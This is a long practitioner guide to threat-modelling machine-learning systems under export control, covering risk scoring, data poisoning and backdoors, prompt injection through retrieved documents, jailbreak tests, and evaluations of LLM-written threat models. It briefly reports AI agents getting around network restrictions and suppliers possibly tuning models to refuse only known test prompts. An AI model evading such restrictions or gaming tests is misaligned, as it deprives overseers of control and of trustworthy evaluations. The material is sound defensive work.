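Many teams rate each threat's likelihood and impact, then multiply the two. SAFECode's *Tactical Threat* (2017), guidance from a software industry group, describes using such ratings to prioritise defences.

Multiplying likelihood by impact can mislead. On a scale of 1 to 5, a constant nuisance (5 × 1) and a rare disaster (1 × 5) get the same score, which is how the 2026 version of STRIDE-AI came to rate the worst possible poisoning of a model's weights as a low risk. The ratings are also ordinal, meaning that they only put things in order. A 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely as a 2, so it is unclear what the product of two ratings means. *Prioritization Threats Using KM Algebra* presents a way to combine ratings that uses only their order. In a preliminary case study, this method ranked threats in a significantly different order from DREAD, an older Microsoft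 system that combines five ratings, but the study doesn't show which order was better.

The Shostack + Friends Blog makes the more basic objection that nobody can complete a task like "Estimate the likelihood that an attacker will...", because the reader may know no more than whoever wrote the guidance. In 2008 Shostack had made the milder point that such estimates are hard for companies whose software runs in many places. They are easier for the machine shop, which has one system and a short list of suppliers, but it still has no data on how often photo agencies turn dishonest.

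*Zen and the art of not quantifying risk*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that the work of dealing with a risk depends mainly on the change it requires. If thousands of customers rely on an interface with weak authentication, a precise risk score won't make the interface easier to replace, and a "high" label that stays open for a year causes trouble with auditors. Shostack thinks rough categories may be enough, such as small, medium and large, or possible, plausible and probable.

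In an exchange reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, Wendy Nather says that no threat model is complete without probability. Shostack accepts that probability matters, but asks whether a team should assess the same issue twice, once in the threat model and again when it sorts its bugs.

### FRAME

FRAME is an attempt to base the ranking on published experiments. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, designed it for people who know their own system well but aren't experts in attacks on machine learning. It has four main steps:

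1. *Describe the system.* The owner picks one threat actor, such as a supplier or a customer, and fills in a questionnaire. It asks about the model's task, data and architecture, how easily this actor could do things that attacks require (for example, alter the training data), and how severe each of 11 outcomes would be. The answers about ease and severity become numbers from 0 to 1. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system.
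2. *Calculate feasibility.* A prepared table links each attack to the conditions it needs. FRAME multiplies the scores for those conditions, so an attack that depends on one nearly impossible step scores low. It does this separately for digital attacks (a changed file) and physical ones (a marked object), puts the results on a logarithmic scale, and stretches them so that they run from 0 to 1.
3. *Look up success rates.* FRAME searches a dataset of published attacks for close matches. If there are none, it relaxes the criteria and gives less weight to less similar experiments.
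4. *Combine the numbers.* The likelihood *L* and final score *S* are:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *F*₁*R*₁)(1 − *F*₂*R*₂)

*S* = 10 × *L* × *I*

*F* is feasibility, *R* is the success rate and *I* is impact. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for digital and physical attacks.

For example, suppose the shop's team scores a backdoor that someone can trigger digitally, by editing a photograph, or physically, by marking a part. With illustrative values of 0.8 and 0.6 for the digital trigger and 0.5 and 0.4 for the physical one, *L* is 1 − (0.52 × 0.80), or 0.58. If the impact is 0.9, the score is 5.3 out of 10.

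A team using the method should correct the paper's formula for impact. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the outcomes, but the printed formula multiplies (1 − severity) across the outcomes, so impact falls instead. They presumably meant to subtract that product from 1. Two outcomes with severities of 0.8 and 0.5 would then give an impact of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

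FRAME avoids part of Shostack's objection because it doesn't estimate whether an attacker will try. Its "likelihood" is closer to the chance that an attack would work if somebody tried it. The success rates come from academic papers, which probably over-represent attacks that worked. In the dataset, 56% of the publications are about computer vision, so FRAME has more evidence on systems like the crack detector than on the chatbot. ChatGPT extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

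Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware detector and a satellite communication system. In the example they describe most fully, an online shop's model decides which product reviews appear first, and the attacker can post reviews. The highest-scoring threat, at 5.98, was an attacker who keeps submitting variations of a review to see which ones rise. Attacks that slow the system down scored 2.85 at most. The developers agreed with this order because users would soon notice a slow page, while manipulated rankings could mislead buyers.

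Three experts gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems. They scored it after seeing its rankings, which makes agreement easier than if they had first written their own. Shapira and colleagues didn't compare FRAME with another method or check its rankings against real attacks. The experts noticed that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs, although a large number may give the attacker away.

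FRAME has a bigger gap for export-sensitive systems. It starts from a threat actor, and none of its 11 outcomes is the release of information to someone who cannot lawfully receive it. Its ranking would therefore omit the foreign engineer who asks about a bracket.

### An order for the machine shop

The shop should therefore leave probable breaches of export law out of its risk scoring. It should fix each data flow involved, get a licence for it or shut it down. A company can accept the risk that its website goes down for an afternoon, but it can't lawfully tolerate unlicensed releases just because they score only 4.

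The team can sort the remaining threats as possible, plausible or probable, and note for each how much damage it would do, whether the damage is reversible, and what the fix would cost. Shostack points out that some minor issues are worth fixing "while the hood is open". For example, if the shop has to rebuild its search index to record who may receive each drawing, it can also record who uploaded each one, which will help it trace planted documents.

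### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, three US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). Its intended readers include defence contractors. It recommends ten practices:

- use reliable sources and record where data came from
- check that data hasn't changed in storage or transit
- sign each approved revision
- use trusted computing infrastructure
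- classify data and control access to it
- encrypt it
- store it on certified devices
- use privacy-preserving techniques
- delete data securely
- keep reassessing the risks

There appears to be no second version, but the agencies have since published related guidance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued advice on AI supply chains in October 2025, and agencies from seven other countries joined it for a revised edition in March 2026. The revision added sections on quarantining outside data and testing models' performance, according to the Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). A separate 30-page guide to AI agents followed in May. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first on that subject from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

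### Records, signatures and suppliers

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a signing framework. The signer puts information about the file into a signed statement, and anyone who uses the file can verify it through a transparency log.

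These measures are good at stopping changes made after approval, such as split-view poisoning. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the picture there. According to the NSA guidance, this can cost about $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for one. If the list includes a hash of each picture, the shop's download program can reject any that have changed. Hashes don't stop frontrunning, where an attacker edits Wikipedia just before its scheduled snapshot, because the curator then hashes the poisoned page. According to an analysis the guidance cites, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

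The dishonest photo agency defeats signatures in the same way, since it alters its photographs before signing them. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of the supply-chain guidance, acknowledges that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication. Records still help if the shop later learns that the agency is dishonest, because it can use them to find every photograph the agency sent and every model trained on those photographs.

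Signing a finished model leaves gaps too. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that no efficient cryptographic method ties a model to the signed data that produced it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) covers quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The shop may run a quantized copy when the developer signed only the original.

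In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), they include each dataset's origin and sensitivity, and the earlier models a model derives from. The sensitivity entry would be a natural place to record an export classification.

Buyers can vet the supplier itself, which Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls "Know Your Supplier". The agencies advise buyers to ask for a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data, and NCSC-NZ suggests putting audit rights into contracts. These checks might lead an honest but careless supplier to improve, but a dishonest one would sign the certificate anyway, and even an honest one can certify only what it knows. None of this guidance includes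 measurements of how much such checks reduce poisoning.

### Inspecting and filtering the data

The evidence for filtering as a defence against a supplier who sends bad data is mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The test used a set of mathematics problems with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

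Results were much better in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which deals with spoken commands. The filter removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most cases and never more than 8% of the clean ones. Yet a few dozen remaining poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply, and in one set of trials, removing 99% of the poison still left 54. A team that judges a filter by the percentage it removes could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

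Knowing what to look for may not be enough to stop data poisoning either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the data. In some tests the defender only suspected poisoning, and in others they knew the exact method and target. The paper reports that poisoning can survive defences of this kind.

The agencies describe filtering as a best-effort task and don't prescribe a method. Some of their other advice is doubtful. The NSA guidance recommends diluting a small amount of poisoned data with clean data, which, as noted earlier, may not work. It also suggests that gradual changes in performance usually mean the world has changed, while abrupt ones point to an attack, but a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses the trigger.

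For web data, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison them all. The shop can't use this check for a controlled part that only one customer makes, but it can photograph some parts itself and compare the agency's pictures with its own.

### Limiting what one source can do

In an ensemble, several models learn from different parts of the data and vote, so if poison reaches only one model, the others can outvote it. This works only if the shop divides the data by supplier, so it doesn't help when all the photographs come from one agency. Suppose one of three suppliers sends 300 altered photographs. If each model learns from one supplier, the dishonest supplier controls one vote in three. If the shop shuffles all the photographs first, each model gets about 100 altered ones and all three may learn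 the backdoor. Each model also has only a third of the data, so accuracy may fall.

Differential privacy prevented extraction in the experiments by Noor and colleagues, but it is weaker against poisoning. It limits the effect of each example, not each supplier, so the effects of a few hundred examples from one supplier can add up.

A common defence against evasion is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Shapira and colleagues use it to show how FRAME might re-rank threats after a defence. The top threat to the review system falls from 5.98 to 1.80, because published experiments suggest that retraining reduces the attack's success rate to 30%. Nobody tested this by attacking the retrained system. The calculation also exaggerates the benefit, because the original score already includes a success rate and FRAME multiplies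 it by the new rate instead of replacing the old one. If an attack with a score of 6.0 had succeeded 40% of the time, a fall to 30% should reduce the score to 4.5, but FRAME would give 1.8.

### Testing for backdoors

A team that suspects a backdoor can look for it in the finished model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) says that methods for detecting or disabling backdoors after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. The shop has both for its crack detector, if it takes the clean photographs itself. A company that uses a supplier's model through an API can't access the internals, so it must rely on the supplier to run these checks.

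A team can also filter suspicious inputs while the model is in use, for example by removing words that make a sentence unusually hard to predict. *BhashaGuard* (2026) points out that this leaves the backdoor in the weights and depends on recognising the trigger. A strange string of symbols might stand out, but the company name in Hu and colleagues' folder path would look normal.

NCSC-NZ also suggests pruning or fine-tuning a model, which can disrupt malicious changes but often makes the model perform worse. In the earlier experiments, further training on clean data removed some backdoors and barely affected others. Passing a test should therefore raise the shop's confidence in a model only slightly, and a person should still inspect any part whose failure could hurt someone.

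### Controlling retrieval, actions and queries

The most useful defence for the chatbot is to check permissions before the search, so that the model never receives a drawing the user isn't allowed to see. An instruction such as "don't reveal controlled drawings" comes too late, because the drawing is already in the model's context and a planted document or a clever question may get the model to reveal it. The permission check fails if a drawing is mislabelled or the user's record is out of date.

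OWASP AI Exchange recommends protecting a retrieval store as carefully as training data, since both control what the model does. The shop could quarantine customers' uploads and let the chatbot search only documents an employee has approved. That would stop many hidden instructions, though a reviewer could easily miss a wrong hardening temperature.

Some bad documents will get through, so the team also has to limit what retrieved text can trigger. Ordinary code outside the model can require a person's approval before the chatbot sends an email, or block email altogether once the chatbot has read a customer's upload. Filtering alone is weaker. In the chatbot study by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 15% of attacks still succeeded after cleaning and tagging the text. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance, an attacker who makes ten has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking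 actions doesn't stop a bad document from putting a false fact in the chatbot's answer.

Query limits are meant to slow extraction and the trial and error behind many evasion attacks, but they do little against an attacker with many accounts. A limit of 1,000 queries would not have stopped the average account in the extraction campaigns Anthropic reported. The shop can also have the crack detector answer "pass" or "fail" without a confidence score. FRAME then gives a score of zero to attacks that need confidence scores, but the top threat to the review system needed only the model's decisions.

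### Defences that export control demands

Many companies that hold controlled technology write a technology control plan, which sets out how they will keep it from people who are not allowed to receive it. The plan usually covers locked rooms, computer security, staff screening, training and internal checks. A licence for a foreign employee may require such a plan. A plan written for a file server needs updating for an AI system, and should cover every copy of controlled data that the team marked on its diagram and say who may see each. Zhang and colleagues define eight roles in running a machine-learning system securely, from data engineer to business stakeholder. The shop could use a list like this to check whether it has forgotten to record anyone's nationality or access.

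Separate indexes are safer than one index with a filter, because a mistake in the filter can expose everything. If different licences cover different drawings, the shop can build one index for each set of drawings and have the chatbot search only the sets that the user may receive. Five sets then need only five indexes, even though there are 32 possible combinations that a user might be allowed to see.

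That solution doesn't work for models, because fine-tuning mixes all five sets in the same weights. The NSA guidance says organisations should generally classify a system's output at the same level as its input. If the shop applied this rule to a model fine-tuned on all five sets, only people cleared for every set could use it. The shop would need a separate model for each combination of clearances its staff hold. Keeping controlled drawings in the indexes and out of the training data would be much cheaper.

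The company has to check a user's nationality when they ask a question, as well as when it hires them, because licences expire and people travel. Under the arms rules, the record must include past citizenships. US employment law restricts discrimination based on citizenship or national origin, so the company should get legal advice before using these records for anything except controlling access to controlled data.

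Administrators can often read everything on a server without appearing in the application's list of users. The shop can reduce this risk by holding the encryption keys itself and giving them only to authorised people. OWASP AI Exchange also suggests confidential computing, which hides data and model weights from engineers even during processing. Neither measure helps if a foreign administrator can change the access rules, so the shop should also restrict who can edit them.

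### Where the two aims conflict

Export control limits who may inspect data for poisoning, so the shop might have only two employees who can check photographs of a missile part. It could ask an outside specialist to examine the agency's photographs of uncontrolled parts. This might expose an agency that poisons everything it sends, but not one that poisons only the photographs of the missile part.

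Several other defences help with one aim at the expense of the other:

| Measure | How it helps | What it makes harder | A possible compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential computing | Engineers can't read controlled data | Nobody notices odd examples during training | Authorised staff inspect the data first |
| Full logs | The team can trace an attack | The logs become another store of controlled data | Record document numbers instead of passages |
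| Permanent provenance records | Nobody can hide a change | The team can't delete a drawing it should never have had | Put hashes in the record and keep drawings elsewhere |
| Separate models | Each user gets only permitted information | Each model has less data and fewer suppliers to compare | Share one model trained on uncontrolled data |
| Federated learning | Training data can stay in its own country | Any participant can poison the shared model | Admit only vetted participants |

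In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and sends a central server only the changes to the model. OWASP AI Exchange says this can make it easier to comply with laws on moving data across borders, but warns that a dishonest central party could reconstruct the data from those changes. Before sending any changes, a company with controlled drawings in two countries should therefore find out whether they need a licence.

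## How can a team tell whether its threat model is any good?

The machine shop could put in place every defence on its list and still have a poor threat model, because nobody had thought of the dishonest photo agency. Asking Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", should reveal this. But the original checks for that question, such as whether a diagram exists, show only that the work took place, so the team also has to measure how good it was.

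### Coverage, correctness and effect

Researchers usually compare a team's list of threats with an answer key, often one that experts have written. This gives two numbers:

- *Coverage*, or recall, is the share of the threats in the key that the team found.
- *Correctness*, or precision, is the share of the team's own threats that are right.

Suppose the key for the shop's system has 20 threats, and the team lists 30, of which 12 match the key. Its coverage is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/30, or 40%. Neither number means much alone, because a team could get full coverage by copying a whole catalogue of attacks, or perfect precision by listing one obvious threat. The key may also be incomplete. If the experts forgot the photo agency, a team that finds it may lose marks.

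Neither number measures whether threat modelling changed the system. To find out, the team has to compare the design before and after it, and look for each promised defence in the running system. Researchers rarely measure this. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did show that attacks on their chatbot succeeded less often after they changed it, but they chose both the attacks and the defences.

### Experiments on STRIDE

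The best controlled evidence compares STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction, in which a team examines each exchange between elements, such as a device sending a command to a server. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, analyse a home monitoring system with one of the two variants. The earlier experiment they repeated had 110 students, who worked in larger teams and had more time.

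| | Precision, original | Precision, replication | Correct threats per hour, original | Correct threats per hour, replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per element | 0.62 | 0.40 | 4.35 | 2.5 |
| Per interaction | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or speed, and a different variant came out slightly ahead in each. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equally good, but the data didn't show that they were. The original experiment did find a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall because the researchers didn't count the threats that students missed.

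The low precision is partly due to strict marking. A threat without a written description or assumption counted as wrong, and one pair submitted 63 wrong threats. A threat also had to have the expected STRIDE category and element type, so a student who wrote "tampering" next to an external entity could have lost a mark for an entry that would have caught the photo agency.

Most of these students were new to threat modelling, and professionals may do better. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a case study of an organisation that adopted threat modelling for the first time, using a technique from military planning. According to Mbaka and Tuma, its 25 practitioners produced very accurate results.

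### Methods scored on machine-learning threats

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies three AI-specific methods to one small company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of a language model. One method builds on STRIDE, another (ADMIn) starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs, and the third is ThreatFinderAI, the tool by von der Assen and colleagues. The paper compares the threats each method found with the nine applicable categories in the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for language models.

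ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four of the nine, and the STRIDE-based method covered three. All three methods covered poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and attacks that use up computing power. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection. None covered supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency, so a team that relied on any of them would need another way to examine its base model's supplier.

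Even these scores depend on generous marking. The STRIDE-based method doesn't list data poisoning, but the researchers gave it credit for finding that threat because a team could treat poisoning as tampering. As the photo agency example shows, a team can easily miss that connection. The Top 10 is also deliberately incomplete, so a method could have scored nine out of nine and still missed threats.

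Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods, and ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every question. One developer said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own." But like the experts who scored FRAME's rankings, the developers judged finished work. They had only read a report of the results, so their ratings can't show how well they would have used the methods themselves.

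### What a completeness score of 0.93 measures

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, uses 45 sources to build a general threat model with 24 kinds of attack. Karagjaur tested the threat model by comparing it with Mistral Small 3.1, a downloadable language model, and reported a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1.

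The threat model has seven types of system asset, such as the input interface, the model and the hardware. Each type scored 1 if Mistral's system clearly had a matching component, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Six scored 1 and the training system scored 0.5, which gives 6.5/7, or 0.93.

The score therefore counts only assets, so Karagjaur could have deleted all 24 attacks without changing it. It shows that the assets in the threat model exist in the real system, but not that the threat model includes every part of that system. If a company added a retrieval store that the threat model didn't mention, the score would stay at 0.93. One of the seven assets, the processing system, is made up of three of the others, so those three count twice. Karagjaur also did all the scoring and acknowledges that this may have introduced bias.

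The training system scored 0.5 because Mistral had published instructions for fine-tuning but not for the original training. Because of that score, Karagjaur classed threats to the training system as inapplicable. But Mistral must have trained the model somehow, and missing documentation is a reason to worry more about poisoning. A team that uses someone else's model should mark such threats "unknown".

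### Who takes part

Who does the threat modelling may matter as much as the method. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. People with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, but the researchers found no such link for a background in machine learning.

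With 12 people, this is at most a hint. Ten of them had worked in machine learning, which left only two for comparison. The p-value was 0.056 for machine learning experience and 0.035 for security work, against a usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists.) The professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical STRIDE threats to machine learning.

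In a second study, 15 students attempted two short hacking challenges. In one, they tried to sabotage a bakery's chatbot by poisoning it, which meant sending it misleading messages that it would learn from. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether the students would now spot poisoning in a diagram. Still, the exercise takes 15 minutes and would introduce the shop's engineers to poisoning.

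### Threat models written by language models

A company short of experts may be tempted to have a language model write the threat model. Grofsky (2025) developed AegisShield for this purpose. It uses an OpenAI model, the STRIDE categories and live feeds of known software flaws. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 of its threats with 243 that experts had written in 15 case studies, and reported three results:

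- The generated threats were significantly easier to read, according to a formula based on the length of words and sentences.
- They were similar in meaning to the experts' threats, according to a calculation that compares texts.
- The tool linked 85.4% of them to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

None of these checks measures precision, the share of listed threats that are real. A false threat can be easy to read, and "the agency can alter the photographs" closely resembles its opposite, "the agency cannot alter the photographs". A link to ATT&CK shows that a technique exists, but not that it would work against the system being modelled. MITRE lists attacks on AI separately, in ATLAS.

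*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) is a newer evaluation with a better answer key. It used two practice applications whose makers had deliberately built in 70 security flaws in total. The researchers gave the applications' diagrams and descriptions to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, and to Microsoft's conventional STRIDE tool. An expert then decided which flaws were covered by the threats each tool listed.

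ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten of the flaws that were in a bank's AI customer-support feature, while ThreMoLIA's best runs found them all. This is some of the clearest evidence that a conventional STRIDE tool can miss AI threats, though the comparison tested the tool's built-in list rather than people who use STRIDE as a prompt.

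The figure of 65 somewhat overstates ThreMoLIA's performance, because it combines the results of two different prompts for the bank. With only the bank's diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of that application's 63 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. Adamov and colleagues also didn't count false positives, reasonably arguing that a threat with no matching flaw can still be valid. The test therefore doesn't measure how much of the output a team would have to throw away.

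Small models do much worse, even on an easier task. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, could sort six known threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. When each model gave its single most likely answer, the best score was 68.75%, on a measure that combines precision and recall and penalises unusable answers. Extra training on security or telecommunications didn't reliably help. This matters to a company with controlled drawings because it may prefer a small model on its own computers to a large one on a supplier's.

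*Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog from about May 2026, examines a threat model that Claude wrote for a small web application. Shostack calls the threat model bad, but "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine." Its list of assets mixes things an attacker might want with methods of attack and their effects, which makes the list hard to act on.

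That is one answer to one prompt, and part of the complaint is that Claude began with assets and attackers instead of Shostack's four questions. Shostack doesn't dispute the flaws Claude found, which included plain-text passwords and a database injection. The worry about non-experts is more convincing. An earlier post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, argues that language models sound confident and write tediously, so readers trust the output and stop paying attention. It concedes that a language model might still be better than no threat modelling, or than threat modelling by untrained people.

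A team can make the output easier to judge by asking for specific threats. In their slides *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a fix, explains why the threat matters and fits the system. "An attacker could poison the training data" does none of this. "The photo agency could alter pictures before signing them, and the shop has no pictures of its own to compare" is a much better start.

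These results go out of date quickly. None of the evaluations used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well find more threats but may also write more persuasively when they are wrong.

### Making an answer key for a controlled system

None of these studies compares threat modelling methods in an export-controlled setting. Their answer keys consist of security flaws, so a method could score 100% and still miss an export violation, such as a foreign engineer with lawful access to the system receiving an answer that it is illegal to give them.

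The shop could make a small answer key of its own. Before the team starts, an export specialist writes down the releases that would need a licence, and a security specialist writes down the attacks. The team then analyses the system without seeing either list. Anything the team misses shows which questions to add next time.

If nobody can write an answer key, two people can analyse the system separately and compare their lists. Suppose Ana finds 20 threats, Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's threats. If he also found half of all the threats, there are about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is probably too low here, because both people are likely to miss the threats that are hard to spot. For example, if both rely on the standard STRIDE chart, both may miss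 the photo agency.

### Trying the attacks

A red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, can correct a judgement made on paper. In the thesis, Karagjaur first rated jailbreaks as less applicable to Mistral Small because Mistral offers a moderation service and an optional safety prompt. Karagjaur then tested the safety prompt with 73 published jailbreaks. Of these, 57 (78%) produced harmful output without the safety prompt and 51 (70%) with it. Karagjaur ran each setup only once, so a difference of six could easily be chance, and the safety prompt that had helped lower the rating made little or no difference.

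The machine shop could try its own listed attacks on a copy of the system:

- An employee alters a few hundred photographs and sends them through the agency's usual route. The team sees whether its checks catch them, and whether a detector trained on them passes cracked parts.
- A tester uploads a drawing with a hidden instruction and asks the chatbot an ordinary question that should retrieve it.
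- A tester logs in with an account that belongs to an invented foreign engineer and asks about a controlled bracket in several different ways.

The testers should use made-up drawings, because a successful test with real ones could be an unlicensed export. They should also repeat each test many times, since a language model may refuse once and comply later.

If testers try only the listed attacks, they test the defences but can't discover threats missing from the list. At least one tester should therefore work without seeing it. If that tester gets in by an unlisted route, the team has found a gap in its threat model.

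### Comparing the model with real incidents

Published incidents are a free but biased test of a threat model. For each incident at a similar system, the team checks whether its own threat model has an entry that would have covered it. For example, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. A team that plans to use agents can check whether its diagram shows the services they would share. The case studies in ATLAS can be used in the same way.

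Incident lists over-represent attacks that somebody noticed. They won't include a backdoor that nobody has triggered, and a company that discovers an unlicensed release has little reason to publicise it. A threat model that covers every known incident may therefore still be weak on poisoning and unlicensed releases. The shop's own near misses, such as a controlled drawing that an employee labelled "public", help fill this gap.

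### When to redo the work

A good threat model becomes a bad one when the system changes and nobody updates it. The team doesn't have to start again each time, but it should agree in advance which changes will reopen which part:

| Change | Example at the shop | What to check again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data source | A second photo agency | Who can alter the data, how much of the training set it makes up, and whether the supplier may see controlled parts |
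| New base model | The chatbot's supplier releases an update | Tests for prompt injection, backdoors and memorised drawings |
| New user group | Staff at an overseas branch get access | Nationality, location, licences and what the search can return |
| Changed rule | A customer's part moves to a different control list | The classification of every copy, and every flow that crosses the export boundary |

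Some of these changes happen without any action by the team, such as when a supplier updates a hosted model overnight or a customer comes under foreign ownership. Someone therefore has to watch for them, and a scheduled review helps catch any they miss.

Repeating the old tests after an update is necessary but may make the model look safer than it is. Karagjaur points out that a supplier might train its model on the prompts that testers submit. The new version could then refuse those exact prompts and still fail on slightly different ones, so the team should also write some new tests after each update.

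## What does a threat model of one export-controlled system look like?

A complete threat model covers all four of Shostack's questions for one system. The system in this example belongs to a US company that makes export-controlled infrared cameras. The company and all its figures are invented, so a real team would have to use its own figures.

### What is the company working on?

The company uses two models. One is a classifier that uses images of finished heat sensors to pick out faulty ones before they go into cameras. The company trained it on 40,000 images from its production line. Company technicians labelled 30,000 of them, and an outside supplier labelled the other 10,000.

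The other is an assistant for 60 engineers and technicians, 12 of whom are foreign persons with no export licence. It is a language model that retrieves passages from 12,000 documents, 1,500 of which are controlled. The Shostack + Friends Blog distinguishes three ways to run a model, and the company uses two of them. It trains the classifier, and it operates the assistant using a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers in the United States.

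The team classifies the products before drawing anything, because the classification determines which data to mark. It first confirms that none of the cameras is on the Munitions List, then checks the Commerce Control List. According to the eCFR, ECCN 6A003 covers cameras with this type of sensor but exempts those that take no more than 9 frames a second. The company's main camera takes 30, so it is controlled, while a cheaper version takes 9 and is exempt from that entry.

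But both versions contain the same sensor, and the list separately controls that sensor and the technology to develop or produce it. A document about the exempt camera can therefore contain controlled technology. The list also covers software "specially designed" for producing these sensors and cameras (ECCN 6D991). The classifier may well qualify, since the company built it only to inspect them.

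The diagram has six external entities: the labelling supplier, the vendors who sell components to the company, the language model's developer, an outside monitoring company, the 48 users who are US persons and the 12 who are foreign persons. It also has five processes and four data stores:

- *Classifier.* An inspection program photographs each sensor, runs the classifier and saves the image in the dataset. A transfer program sends some images to the labelling supplier and saves the files that come back. Training code reads the dataset and writes the weights, which the inspection program loads.
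- *Assistant.* A search program adds documents from staff and vendors to the document store, and finds passages when a user asks a question. The language model uses the passages to write an answer. The assistant saves every question, passage and answer in a log and sends a copy to the monitoring company.

Real diagrams can be much bigger. The email and report system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. They analysed only the processes that used a language model and the flows in and out of those processes. The camera company can't limit its analysis this way, because it would leave out the classifier and the labelling supplier.

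The team draws trust boundaries in black and the export boundary in red, then lists the flows that cross either one:

| Flow | Trust boundary | Export boundary | What makes the release lawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images to the labelling supplier | Crosses | Crosses if any labeller is a foreign person or works abroad | The contract requires US persons working in the US, but nobody has checked |
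| Labelled files from the supplier | Crosses | Doesn't cross | No release |
| Vendors' documents to the search program | Crosses | Doesn't cross | No release |
| Model weights from the developer | Crosses | Doesn't cross | No release |
| Answers to the 12 foreign persons | Doesn't cross | Crosses | A filter is supposed to remove controlled passages |
| Log entries to the monitoring company | Crosses | Crosses, because its support staff work in three countries | Nothing |

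The answers to foreign persons cross only the red line, so checking trust boundaries alone would not have revealed them. The last row is already a finding because the company has been sending controlled passages abroad without authorisation.

### What can go wrong?

The team applies STRIDE to the whole diagram and PHANTOM-B to the assistant. It then asks the OWASP AI Exchange's questions about training and retrieval, and checks every flow that crosses the export boundary. After removing duplicates and trivial threats, it has ten left:

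| Element | Threat | What prompted it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling supplier | The supplier returns altered images or false labels through its normal account | AI Exchange | Keep the original images, accept only labels and inspect a sample |
| Labelling supplier | Foreign labellers see images of controlled sensors | Export boundary | Send nothing more until the supplier shows who does the work and where |
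| Image dataset | An employee changes stored labels | STRIDE (tampering) | Limit who can edit labels and keep a signed copy |
| Classifier weights | Someone copies the weights to a factory abroad | STRIDE (information disclosure) and export boundary | Encrypt the weights and require export approval for each copy |
| Language model | The downloaded model contains a backdoor | PHANTOM-B (training issues) | Accept for now, because the assistant has no tools or internet access |
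| Language model | The assistant gives a wrong calibration temperature and a technician uses it | PHANTOM-B (hallucination) | Show the source passage and require the technician to check it |
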